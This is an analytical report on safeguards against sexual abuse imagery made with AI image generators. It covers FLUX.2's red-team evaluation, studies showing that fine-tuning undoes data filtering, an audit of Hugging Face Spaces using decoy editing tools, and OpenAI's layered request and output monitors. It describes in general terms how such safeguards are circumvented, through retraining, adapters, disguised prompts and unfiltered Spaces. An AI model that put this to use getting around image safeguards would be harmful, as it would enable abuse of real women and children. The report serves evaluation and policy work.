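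Pfefferkorn complains that the public could easily have concluded that Amazon's generators were unusually prone to making CSAM, when the company was trying to keep such material out of them. She also faults Amazon for sending the police useless reports without saying what the reports were.

Report counts can also mislead in a comparison of two hosted generators. Suppose one service receives 1,000 abusive requests and detects 90 percent of them, while another receives 10,000 and detects 5 percent. The first files 900 reports and the second files 500, so the second looks safer even though it receives ten times as many abusive requests.

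OpenAI filed 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, up from about 75,000 in the same months of 2025, according to its *Trust & transparency*. More users, more abuse per user or better detection could each explain the rise. OpenAI says it may send several reports about the same user or file, so the total isn't a count of offenders or images. The developer of an open-weight model has nothing to report about local copies, so it would rank best if developers were ranked by how few reports they file.

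The figures also depend on what the law requires companies to report. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323 percent in 2025, which NCMEC attributes largely to Congress extending the reporting duty to cover it. Just over 300 companies reported anything that year, and five of them sent more than three quarters of all reports. The duty covers offences against children, so these statistics exclude images of adults, which are the main subject of the other evidence here.

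Companies also fail to label much of the AI-generated material they report. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 reported files as AI-generated, while the companies had marked just over 11,000. The reporting form had let companies mark such files since October 2023.

### What a watermark can restore

A developer can't see how people use a model once they download it, because their requests stay on their own computers. Some developers ask for contact details and agreement to a usage policy before a download. Mai and colleagues note that this can record who obtained the file but can't control what they do with it. The developer also has no record of anyone who gets a copy from someone else.

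A watermark, an often invisible signal in a picture that indicates which model made it, could help identify the generators behind some of these images. If separate software adds the mark after generation, it appears only when the user runs that software. A developer can instead train the model to produce pictures that already carry the mark, so anyone who downloads the weights gets the watermarking too. Mai and colleagues find the research divided on whether fine-tuning (further training on new examples) removes such marks. Removal would matter a great deal on the 4chan board, where modified models are so common.

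If a mark survives, a developer can search public sites for pictures from its model and see whether abuse is growing. Researchers could also use marked pictures to check a detector's predictions, which Cui and colleagues could not do. Hawkins and colleagues have proposed marks that identify the account that published a modified model, so that a hub could ban the uploader.

The developer can't see pictures that people make and keep to themselves. But Mai and colleagues suggest that if police find a marked image on a seized computer, they can use the mark to identify which model made it and, with other evidence, to help establish whether the owner created the image or only downloaded it.

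Some image files also carry metadata that lists the model, software and adapters used to make them. IWF analysts use this metadata when they find it, but offenders can often remove all of it. An image with neither metadata nor a watermark could have come from any generator, including one whose developer marks its output.

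## FLUX.2: an outside test before an open-weight release

A developer can't recall a downloaded model or see how people use it, so its best chance to prevent abuse comes before release. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes what the company did before releasing FLUX.2 and reports the results of tests by Cinder, an outside contractor. FLUX.2 succeeds the Flux models, to which a detector attributed about 15 percent of the fully generated images on the 4chan board.

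FLUX.2, released in November 2025, generates pictures from text, edits photographs and combines several pictures into one. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the download page for the largest version, FLUX.2 can reproduce a character from reference pictures without extra training, so people need adapters less. By February 2026 the company had released five open-weight versions: "dev", with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and four smaller "klein" models, which have 4 to 9 billion and are designed to run quickly on people's own machines.

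### Which safeguards stay with a downloaded copy

| Safeguard | What Black Forest Labs did | What happens in a local copy |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Removed several kinds of nude and pornographic material, and known CSAM with the IWF's help | Stays in the weights, though further training can add what the data lacked |
| Safety training | Trained the model further, in several rounds, to suppress certain content in new and edited pictures | Stays in the weights, though further training can weaken it |
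| Filters | Supplied software that checks requests and finished pictures | Works only if the user runs it |
| Watermark | Supplied example code with dev | Works only if the user runs it |
| Licence for dev | Forbade unlawful use and required filters or manual review | Applies in law, but the company can't see private use |

Black Forest Labs says it may check at random whether known deployers of dev use filters or manual review. This could influence a company that builds a public app on the model, but it won't reach someone working alone at home. The company expects people to run the klein models locally more than any others, but two of them don't have even this condition. They come under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict what people use the software for.

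Outsiders can't verify the data filtering. The entry for dev in the European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* records no list of data sources, and *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes that developers of image models usually don't disclose such details.

### What Cinder tested

Cinder tested early, intermediate and final checkpoints so the company could see the effect of its safety training. The testers used about 3,800 prompts, some with text alone and some with one or more pictures. They asked openly for prohibited content in some prompts, and in others they disguised the request or tried to build a prohibited picture from acceptable parts.

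Human labellers judged the results. For NCII, they considered whether the picture showed someone undressed and whether that person was still identifiable. For CSAM, they used criteria consistent with legal definitions.

Cinder also ran the evaluation on other open-weight models, including some developed or funded by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Black Forest Labs reports that its five models had less than a tenth as many violations as these rivals. Safety training had reduced violations by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier checkpoints, and the klein models had the fewest. Further tests suggested that standard filters could block nearly all the remaining violations if deployers use them.

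### How much the figures establish

Black Forest Labs published a chart of each model's violation rate relative to that of the worst model tested, but not the rates themselves. If the worst model fulfilled 80 percent of requests, a model with a tenth of its violations would fulfil 8 percent, and 20 independent attempts would have an 81 percent chance of at least one success. If the worst model fulfilled only 5 percent, that chance would be about 10 percent. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms because the same relative increase can mean very different amounts of harm. For example, a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

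The reduction from earlier checkpoints is hard to interpret for the same reason. It also varies widely, from 77 to 98 percent, which leaves between 23 and 2 percent of the original violations. It measures only the effect of the safety training, so it doesn't show how much the data filtering contributed.

The comparison may overstate FLUX.2's lead over rival models. Black Forest Labs used feedback from outside testers to train dev further before the final evaluation, while the rival developers had no chance to prepare for Cinder's tests. If the final prompts resembled the earlier ones, part of the lead could come from training on that style of request. A different team could measure that part by writing new prompts.

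The company also doesn't explain how Cinder divided the 3,800 prompts. If Cinder split them evenly among ten models, two kinds of harm and two kinds of input, each combination would have had 95 prompts. A model that passed all 95 could still have a true violation rate of about 3 percent. Some rivals could only generate images or only edit them, and Cinder tested them on that task alone, so the models' overall rates cover different mixes of requests.

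Black Forest Labs chose Cinder as the contractor, set its task and published the results itself, so it could present them favourably. But Cinder also got access to unreleased checkpoints and some influence over the release, which independent researchers rarely get. Even a fair amount of bias would not erase a tenfold lead, so FLUX.2 as released probably resists abusive requests better than its rivals. Outsiders cannot tell how often it fails.

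### After someone alters the model

Black Forest Labs says the evaluation "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification", such as further training or LoRA adapters. The company expects its safeguards to be harder to get around than those of other models, because an abuser would need more expertise, data and computing power. It also relies on hubs to remove abusive versions.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, offer a formula that separates what Cinder measured from what it didn't:

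**time an abuser needs = t₁ + t₂ × Q**

Here t₁ is the time it takes to alter the model, t₂ is the time to make and check one picture, and Q is the number of attempts needed for a chosen chance of success. Users of a hosted model usually can't alter it, so its safeguards need to make Q very large. The safeguards of an open-weight model need to make t₁ long, ideally about as long as training a new model from scratch.

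Cinder's tests concern Q for the unaltered model. On a local copy, even a low violation rate gives a manageable Q. At a violation rate of 1 percent, 230 independent attempts give a 90 percent chance of at least one success, and at five seconds per picture they take under 20 minutes. In its reply about alteration, the company made a prediction about t₁, which Cinder didn't measure.

Creţu and colleagues tested filtering that removes pictures of children from the training data. They tried to get models trained on the filtered data to draw a lawful proxy, a child wearing glasses. The best automatic method found only 94 percent of the children in the data, and the filtered models needed at most 12 prompts to produce the proxy with high probability. Further training removed the remaining protection and could restore the missing concept even after perfect filtering. They conclude that current filtering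 of this kind gives open-weight models no protection.

Black Forest Labs filtered sexual images, rather than images of children, from its training data and added safety training, so those numbers don't carry over to FLUX.2. The result for perfect filtering is more worrying for the company because it doesn't depend on how well a developer filters its data.

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, found that filtering reduces unsafe output, but further training can shrink the benefit. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs. The team trained the same small image model on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, then gave each version 10,000 prompts, nine tenths of them meant to draw out unsafe content. A classifier judged 16.6 percent of the outputs unsafe when the training data had no unsafe images, 20.6 percent when 1.2 percent of the training images were unsafe, and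 26.4 percent when 9.6 percent were. Sexual content and nudity were most affected by the change in data. On harmless prompts, about 1 percent of each version's outputs were judged unsafe, so a test with ordinary requests would have missed the effect.

Friedrich and colleagues then trained each version further on about 3,100 attractive, safe pictures. The share of unsafe output from the fully filtered model rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent. Its advantage over the model with 1.2 percent unsafe data shrank from 4 percentage points to 1.3, even though the further training was not meant to undo the filtering. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the new models drew more realistic pictures, which classifiers flag more often. Their "unsafe" category also includes violence and hate, and their models lacked FLUX.2's safety training, so the experiment gives a reason to test altered copies of FLUX.2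 but does not show how much unsafe output those copies would produce.

People have altered FLUX.2. By March 2026, the download page for dev listed 19 retrained versions and 16 adapters. In July, an independent developer released a second full retraining of a klein model. ComfyUI Wiki's *Flux2-Klein-9B-True-V2* (2026) praises the model's realism and does not link it to abuse. Nobody appears to have published a safety test of any altered FLUX.2 model, so the company's prediction remains unconfirmed.

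In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) know of only one leading open-weight model whose developer reported testing it against harmful retraining before release, OpenAI's text model gpt-oss. They also report that outside testers have undone protections against retraining much more easily than the inventors' own results suggested. Much of that evidence comes from text models, but it is a reason not to rely on a developer's expectation alone.

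Testers can examine altered models without making illegal pictures. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) describes two ways to recognise adapters specialised in adult sexual content without generating any images. Both were almost perfect on a controlled set of adapters for Stable Diffusion XL, but according to the paper, adapters in circulation are harder to classify.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

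Black Forest Labs says it had Cinder test rival models to help assess the marginal risk of its releases. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the additional risk that open models create relative to older technology, closed models or some other reference point. They set out six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
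2. Establish the risk that exists without open models.
3. Establish the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues apply the steps to NCII. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot using earlier AI techniques had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. They still judge the marginal risk of open models considerable, because people can adapt the models to a specific person and non-experts can then use the adapted versions. They think it is too late to stop general-purpose models from spreading, but they think hubs can and should remove models tailored for abuse.

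Cinder's comparison provides only part of the evidence for the fourth step. If abusers pick whichever model complies most readily, a new model that refuses more often adds little harm in its original form. Most of the marginal risk would then come from altered copies, and would depend on whether they make more convincing pictures of a chosen person than altered copies of older models do. Altered copies of FLUX.2 might, because FLUX.2 is good at keeping a person's appearance consistent across pictures.

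The choice of baseline can also hide a rise in total harm. A model that fulfils 40 percent of abusive requests looks good beside one that fulfils 60 percent, and better still beside a competitor's later release that fulfils 90 percent, although the first model hasn't changed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* examines the same problem in text models, where comparison with the riskiest models already available can make each new one seem to add little risk. If each of ten releases adds 5 percent to the existing harm, the total rises by 63 percent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to the story of the frog that doesn't notice the water heating up.

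GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that some AI companies' policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones, so one company's weaker safeguards may give others a reason to weaken theirs. For open-weight models, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects justifying a release by comparing it with the developer's previous one, calling this a slippery slope.

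Comparing a new model with existing ones is useful because it shows how much abuse the developer would prevent by withholding it. A baseline from before modern image generators shows how much abuse the whole series of releases has made possible. Absolute violation rates would help with both comparisons, since they don't improve when a competitor releases a less safe model.

Even a well-chosen baseline can't settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their framework doesn't weigh the benefits of release or cover unforeseen risks. Tse and colleagues add that a comparison at release can't establish how much harm the model will cause once people retrain it, and they want later changes to trigger new evaluations.

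### Do developers' choices affect misuse?

Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that safeguards on a new model are pointless if abusers can always use an older one. They argue that developers' decisions about training data and safeguards predictably affect later misuse, and that developers who release capable models without such precautions share responsibility for the harm.

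Their best evidence comes from three generations of Stable Diffusion. They counted the modified models on Civitai tagged for sexual or otherwise explicit content.

| Version | Sexual images in the training data | Tagged models | Tagged models per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered | 186 | 20 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 69 |

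The number of tagged models fell by more than 99 percent between the first two versions. But the ratios imply that the number of other models fell too, from about 76,000 to about 930, so people had largely abandoned version 2 for every purpose. Some users said they left because it couldn't make sexual content, which would make the filtering partly responsible. Others complained that it was bad at celebrities and artists. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design or in users' preferences may have contributed.

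After the complaints, Stability AI appears to have gone back to training on sexual images for Stable Diffusion XL. A developer that filters its data may therefore lose users to one that doesn't. FLUX.2 could be a better test of the argument, because its developer filtered the data and people still want the model. The download page for FLUX.2 dev showed about 223,000 downloads in a month. If FLUX.2 stays popular and few people publish sexual versions of it, unpopularity can't explain why there are so few.

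The evidence from video models is weaker. Kamachee and colleagues searched Reddit, Civitai and an archive of Civitai for ten open-weight video models. Alibaba's Wan accounted for 40 percent of the search results in sexual Reddit forums and 16 percent in ordinary ones. Alibaba had reported, in a single sentence, that it filtered its training data, so either the filtering was poor or it didn't matter much. Mochi 1, whose developer reported no safeguards, accounted for 0.2 percent of the results in the sexual forums and 4.4 percent in the ordinary ones. On Civitai, Wan accounted for 94 percent of the sexual videos and 91 percent of the rest, which suggests that people chose it mainly because it was good.

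These searches counted all sexual content, much of it probably lawful, as a stand-in for NCII. They show that misuse concentrates on a few models, but not that safeguards are the reason. Kamachee and colleagues say they couldn't study that link directly because developers disclose so little. None of the ten developers reported safety training against sexual content or tests after harmful retraining, and only one answered the researchers' questions. Black Forest Labs has disclosed far more about FLUX.2.

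Kamachee and colleagues cite research on piracy to answer the argument that safeguards are futile because models that can be misused are already public. Removing links to pirated works from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, although determined people could still find free copies. Many of those who make NCII are teenagers with little technical skill, and a small obstacle may stop them. The piracy comparison fits removing models from hubs better than adding safeguards to one new model, because a teenager whose request FLUX.2 refuses can try an undressing app. Built-in safeguards should matter more as older models fall behind and app makers replace them with newer ones.

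Safeguards in the weights also restrict lawful users. Kamachee and colleagues accept that a model needs much the same abilities to make consensual sexual images as non-consensual ones, so a developer can hardly remove one use and keep the other. Creţu and colleagues found that removing images of children from the training data also made it harder to generate playgrounds and young women. Friedrich and colleagues detected no loss of image quality from filtering, but their quality measures don't cover every ability that filtering might remove.

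## Hugging Face Spaces: open-weight models run as free web tools

Black Forest Labs leaves it to whoever runs FLUX.2 to use its filters, but many people who use open-weight models never run one themselves. They visit a Space, a web page on Hugging Face that runs a model on Hugging Face's computers for any visitor. In July 2026 AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, published an audit of Spaces. It examined how many have filters, whether the leading editing tools will undress someone in a picture, and what visitors ask for.

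### Who runs a Space

A developer publishes the weights, someone else writes a short program that connects them to a web page, and Hugging Face runs the program. Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview* lists graphics processors that the page's author can rent for $0.40 to $23.50 an hour. Authors can also use a shared pool of processors for free. According to Hugging Face's *Spaces ZeroGPU*, visitors to Spaces that use the pool get two minutes of processor time a day without an account, or five with a free one. If an edit takes three to five seconds, as with FLUX.1 Kontext, two minutes is enough for 24 to 40 edits.

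The free processors on Spaces have 48 gigabytes of memory, far more than most home computers have for graphics. *Hugging Face*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, calls Spaces an easy route for people with less technical experience. People making requests on 4chan could use a Space without the hardware or skill they lack.

As with a hosted service, the author of a Space can filter requests and finished pictures, and Hugging Face can remove the Space or refuse to run it. But the weights are open, so removing a Space doesn't stop people from running the same model elsewhere. Anyone can also copy a public Space, and a free account in good standing can host two copies on Hugging Face's free processors. If Hugging Face removes the original, the copies keep running until the company finds them too.

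### Filters in the code

For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task on 25 June 2026. They used a language model, GLM-5.2, to read the code of those that produce images or video. This review covered nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). About 15 Spaces (3 percent) had code to check the finished picture, and none checked the request or the uploaded photograph.

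Even those 15 may not be well protected, because most use Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which appears to be the filter that missed most harmful attempts in Wang and colleagues' test.

A Space with no filter in its code could still block a request, because its model may have had safety training or the Space may pass requests to another company's server that has its own filter. Reading the Space's code doesn't reveal either safeguard. Authors on paid plans can also hide their code while keeping the tool public, and nobody outside Hugging Face can review the code of those Spaces.

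Bouchaud and Semenzin report no manual check of GLM-5.2's work on the code. If it overlooked ten filters, the true share would be 5 percent instead of 3, but it would still be true that very few authors add a filter.

### One request to nine editing tools

The lack of filters would matter little if the models themselves refused. To test whether they do, Bouchaud and Semenzin took the models behind the image-editing Spaces that ranked highest in Hugging Face's default search order and asked each to undress a woman in a picture. They used one plain instruction and didn't try to get around any safeguard. The woman was AI-generated, so the test harmed nobody, but a model that complies would probably do the same with a photograph of a real woman.

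Seven of the nine tools complied. WIRED reports that most of the tools were presented as general image editors, not as undressing tools. Stan contrasts them with Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, which refuse such requests, although the audit didn't include either.

Seven of the nine Spaces complied, or 78 percent, but nine is a small sample. If they had been drawn at random from all image-editing Spaces, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share that comply would run from about 40 to 97 percent. They came from the top of the ranking, so they are good evidence about the tools a visitor sees first but weak evidence about the rest.

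The exact share hardly matters to an abuser. Someone who picks two of the nine Spaces at random has only a 1 in 36 chance of picking the two that refused, and anyone who tries three will find one that complies. When a hosted service refuses a request, it at least keeps that service from being used to harm people, but a user refused by one Space can quickly open another that complies.

Because each model received only one request, the test can't give a violation rate for any of them. The two that refused might have complied on a second try or with different wording.

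### A week of requests to decoy tools

Outsiders usually can't see what people ask for, so Bouchaud and Semenzin put up their own image-editing Spaces, which looked like working tools but generated nothing. When visitors uploaded a picture and typed an instruction, the Space logged what they submitted and showed them a generic error message.

In a week the decoys collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. The researchers classified them with Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model that reads text and images, and checked some of its answers by hand. Several published percentages are percentages of a subset of the submissions, so the table converts them to approximate counts.

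| Submissions | Published percentage | Approximate number | Share of all 1,081 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73 percent of all | 789 | 73 percent |
| Seeking to undress or sexualise the person pictured | 83 percent of the sexual ones | 655 | 61 percent |
| The same, where that person is a woman | 95 percent of the row above | 622 | 58 percent |
| Sexual and concerning a minor | 6.7 percent of the sexual ones | 53 | 4.9 percent |

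The remaining 292 or so submissions were ordinary edits, such as restoring an old photograph. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), a technical note AI Forensics published in August, puts the share concerning children at up to 4.5 percent of all submissions. That would be about 49 submissions instead of 53, and the note doesn't explain the difference.

The 655 submissions are not a count of attempts to make NCII, because Bouchaud and Semenzin say they don't know how many of the people pictured were real rather than AI-generated. Some users may also have uploaded pictures of themselves or of a consenting partner. Recognisable people account for only 3.6 percent of requests. This fits the evidence from 4chan, but both findings have the same weakness, since an unrecognised person may be AI-generated.

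### Is 73 percent a lower bound?

Bouchaud and Semenzin call their 73 percent a lower bound on the share of explicit content that such Spaces process, because they didn't present the decoys as sexual tools. This is convincing for Spaces that advertise undressing, which presumably attract even more sexual requests. But most of the leading tools they tested were general editors, like the decoys, and the true share for those tools could be lower than 73 percent.

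A new Space with no reputation may attract an unusually large share of people looking for a tool without filters. Someone who wants to remove a background can do it on a phone or in ChatGPT, but someone ChatGPT has just refused has more reason to try an unfamiliar free tool. A well-known Space also gets visitors who have read about the model and want to see what it can do. The decoys carried a notice telling people not to upload personal information or content they had no rights to, which could have put off careful people with ordinary requests or some of the abusers.

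The error message may also have raised the share of sexual requests. A visitor who suspects a filter may reword the request and try again, while one who wanted a photograph restored may leave. If half the visitors wanted sexual pictures and each sent 2.7 different requests for every one sent by each of the others, 73 percent of the submissions would be sexual. People also send repeated requests to working tools to get a better picture, so the size of this effect is unclear.

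Removing duplicates could have raised or lowered the figure, depending on what counted as a duplicate, which the audit doesn't specify. If the researchers removed only repeats of the same instruction with the same picture, they mostly removed retries by the same person. If they compared only the instructions, many people's requests to remove a background would have been counted once, while long, peculiar sexual requests would all have stayed. If 300 ordinary requests were removed this way, the true share would be 789 out of 1,381, or 57 percent.

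Gemma's classification errors matter less for this figure. If it recognised 95 percent of sexual requests and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others, the true share would be about 76 percent. If it instead wrongly flagged 20 percent of the others, the true share would be about 71 percent.

The figure for minors is much more sensitive to classification errors, because the requests involve far more adults than minors. If 750 of the sexual requests concerned adults and Gemma misclassified 3 percent of them as children, those errors alone would account for more than 20 of the 53 cases. The model could also have classified older-looking teenagers as adults. At least one request stated a child's age, so not every case depends on estimating age from a picture. The audit gives no error rate for this category.

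Sampling error is hard to calculate too. If the 1,081 requests were independent, the margin of error on the 73 percent figure would be under 3 percentage points. But the researchers kept nothing that would identify a visitor, so they can't tell how many people sent the requests. If each person sent five requests of the same kind, the margin would be about 6 points. Giving each visit a random number, deleted after a day, would have let them count visitors without identifying them.

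The 73 percent is therefore best read as an estimate for new, unadvertised editing tools on one site in one week. It doesn't cover Spaces for translation or chat, and it measures the mix of requests, not how many real Spaces receive. Misuse exposure also depends on that number, which only Hugging Face and Space creators can count. Still, even without advertising, the decoys received more than 90 requests a day to undress or sexualise someone, which shows that demand exists.

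### The ethics of a decoy

The visitors didn't agree to take part in a study, and the error message misled them about why they got no picture. Asking for consent would have defeated the purpose, since few people would submit an abusive request if they knew the tool was recording them. Bouchaud and Semenzin argue that the design was proportionate because it revealed a real risk, generated nothing harmful and collected as little data as possible.

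The researchers logged only what users submitted, without account names, device identifiers or internet addresses, and say that no user can be identified from the data. But the submissions included pictures, which can identify the people in them. Those people had not consented to the edits or the research. A future study could classify each picture when it arrives and delete it immediately, but then nobody could recheck the classification by hand.

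Bouchaud and Semenzin also say that they didn't encourage misuse, because they never marketed the decoys for it or planted examples. This is a fair defense, since visitors decided for themselves what to ask for and the site already offered many similar-looking working tools. A decoy named or illustrated as an undressing tool would have been harder to defend, and would have measured only how people respond to such an advertisement.

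The requests concerning minors pose a harder problem. The researchers kept no identifiers, so they had nothing to help police trace the roughly 53 submissions, some of which may have come from people who are a danger to a particular child. Keeping identifiers would have meant secretly collecting personal data on every visitor, including those who only wanted a background removed. Visitors could also upload existing CSAM, which a research group may have no legal right to hold. Anyone repeating the experiment could agree on a procedure with a hotline such as the IWF before opening the tool to visitors.

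Publishing also risked directing more people to the tools. The researchers judged that large numbers of users were already finding them and that not publishing would do more harm. They told Hugging Face before publishing and included some of its feedback.

### What the platform owes

Bouchaud and Semenzin ask Hugging Face to moderate the tools, but don't accuse it of creating them. The company forbids sexual content made without consent and any sexual content involving minors. In its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, it recognised "the responsibility that comes with potentially amplifying harm". A user had also warned about Spaces and innocent people's photographs in a post on the company's forum called *Urgent Community Concern*.

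A rule against tools made for abuse wouldn't cover most of the seven that complied. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, describes such a rule in *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024). It bars tools designed to make NCII but favours allowing tools that also have legitimate uses. This makes sense for a site that mostly distributes code for others to run. But Hugging Face runs the Spaces itself, so it can reasonably set conditions on what a tool does as well as on what its author intended. For example, it could require a working filter before giving an image editor free processor time.

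In November 2025 the company accepted a more limited duty in Australia. After warnings from eSafety, it changed its terms to require account holders to reduce the risk of anyone using their models to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face must enforce those terms when it learns of a breach, and risks penalties of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars if eSafety finds that it hasn't. The change doesn't cover sexual images of adults. It also leaves the precautions to uploaders, and seven months later the audit found almost no filters in the code of popular Spaces.

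Hugging Face did not answer WIRED's numerous questions about its moderation, but some pages promoting undressing services disappeared after the magazine contacted it. The Joint Economic Committee's letter, sent two days after WIRED's article, cites the magazine for two statements by the company. Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of editing tools use safeguards, which it said it was working to address. It also said that filtering requests or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. Paul Bouchaud, who led the audit, told WIRED that the company could easily filter a system's inputs and outputs.

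A Space can run almost any program its author writes, so no single filter would be guaranteed to catch every request and picture. But most of the popular image-editing Spaces share a common structure. Bouchaud and Faddoul found that 83 percent of the 55 most "trending" ones, about 46, use Gradio, a standard toolkit for building such pages. Hugging Face's free processors work only with Gradio, so the company could start by filtering the Spaces that run on them.

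### Testing Spaces automatically

Bouchaud and Faddoul propose testing the tools instead of watching every request. Gradio lets another program operate almost any page built with it, so a testing program can submit a picture of a clothed person with an instruction to undress them. One piece of software then checks the result for sexual content, and another compares the face with the one in the original picture. The testing program flags the Space only if the result is sexual and the face still matches.

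The face comparison is necessary because a nude with a different face isn't an intimate image of the person in the photograph. Both checks can use existing free software. AI Forensics built such a system, ran it on Hugging Face in August 2026, and found multiple Spaces that could undress people. The note doesn't give the number of Spaces or the system's error rates.

Bouchaud and Faddoul name several limits of the method. Someone has to choose how similar two faces must be to count as a match, and a strict threshold misses altered but recognisable faces, while a loose one matches strangers. Nudity detectors also miss some abuse, because some of the decoys' visitors wanted degrading pictures of clothed women. The test doesn't cover tools that generate images of a celebrity from a name alone, because there is no original photograph to compare.

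An author could also add a filter that blocks the test but little else, or change the Space after it passes. Hugging Face could catch later changes by repeating the test whenever it rebuilds a Space, which it does each time the author updates the code. Private copies are harder for outsiders to test, but Hugging Face runs those too. Testing Spaces would not affect models that people download from the site. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found many abusive models still available there in June 2026.

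### Reactions in the United States and France

Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive on 30 July 2026 and asked for answers by 20 August. She asked how many Spaces the company has found that can make NCII, how many it has removed, and whether it has ever tried the filtering it calls impossible. She also asked the company to explain the duties of the platform, the author of a Space, the model's developer and any outside service provider.

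Hassan also asks how someone can tell Hugging Face that a tool on its site was used to make intimate images of them. The ordinary route is to report the repository, but according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion, so a woman who complains may draw attention to the tool and to herself.

France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service that receives reports of illegal online content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). The Commission said on 30 July that it was examining the findings. It pointed to the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and to parts of the AI Act due to take effect three days later (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). The EU's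 separate ban on undressing tools came into force on 2 December (Euronews, 2026, *UE : l’interdiction des IA de deepfakes sexuels entre en vigueur*).

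## Hosted generators tested by their developer and by outsiders

Hugging Face leaves filtering to the people who build Spaces, and few add any. OpenAI keeps the weights of its image models on its own servers and checks both requests and the images generated. It tests these checks itself and publishes the results in system cards, which describe a model's risks and safeguards. Outsiders can test only the finished product. In 2026 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, twice tested whether six image generators would make false election images.

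### The checks around the model

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers two models from September 2026, called Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI filters their training data, but most of the safeguards it describes surround the model:

1. A language model compares each request with OpenAI's policies and refuses those that break them, before the image model receives anything.
2. A separate monitor, a model trained to reason about intent and policy, examines the text and any uploaded pictures and can stop the generation.
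3. The same monitor examines the finished picture before the user sees it.
4. Automated systems and human reviewers later look for patterns of misuse, and OpenAI suspends some of the accounts responsible.

The system also checks uploads and instructions together, because each may be harmless alone but harmful in combination. For example, adding handcuffs to a photograph of an actor in costume is harmless, but adding them to a photograph of a mayor could produce a false news picture.

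OpenAI describes its account reviews in detail only for biological misuse, such as images that explain how to make a pathogen. For other subjects, it mentions broader monitoring and enforcement but doesn't say how many blocked requests lead to a suspension.

Account reviews can reveal a campaign that no single request would give away. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts that in October 2026 OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in real outlets. A request to write a news story under a given name looks ordinary. The case involved text rather than images. It also shows that account reviews can come too late to prevent harm, since real outlets had already published some of the stories.

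### What the checks stop

OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce prohibited pictures, and software labelled the output. The table shows the results for Sunburst and the older Images 2.0 model in some of the categories.

| Kind of request | Safe picture made | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Unsafe picture shown by Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |
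| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
| Other, including fabricated or compromising pictures of real people | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |

Adding the blocked requests to the unsafe pictures shown gives a rough upper limit on the share of requests that would produce unsafe pictures without any blocking. That limit is 23 percent for all requests and almost 90 percent for sexual requests. The true share could be lower because OpenAI blocks some requests before generating a picture, and some of those pictures might have been safe. The low rate of 0.52 percent for sexual requests therefore depends heavily on filters that OpenAI can run because it hosts the model. Black Forest Labs had to train more of its protection into FLUX.2's weights.

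Nine in ten political requests led to a picture that the software labeled safe, so labeling errors could change the political result much more than the sexual one. If the software missed a violation in 1 percent of those pictures, the true rate of unsafe political pictures would be about 1.3 percent instead of 0.35 percent. The same error would raise the sexual rate only from 0.52 to about 0.62 percent. OpenAI acknowledges that the automatic labels may contain errors but gives no error rate.

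The categories also don't match the harms that matter most here. OpenAI puts fabricated and compromising pictures of real people under "other", along with religious satire and several unrelated things. A fake photograph of a candidate taking a bribe might be counted there instead of under "political". A reader therefore can't take 0.35 percent as the rate for election deepfakes, or 0.52 percent as the rate for NCII.

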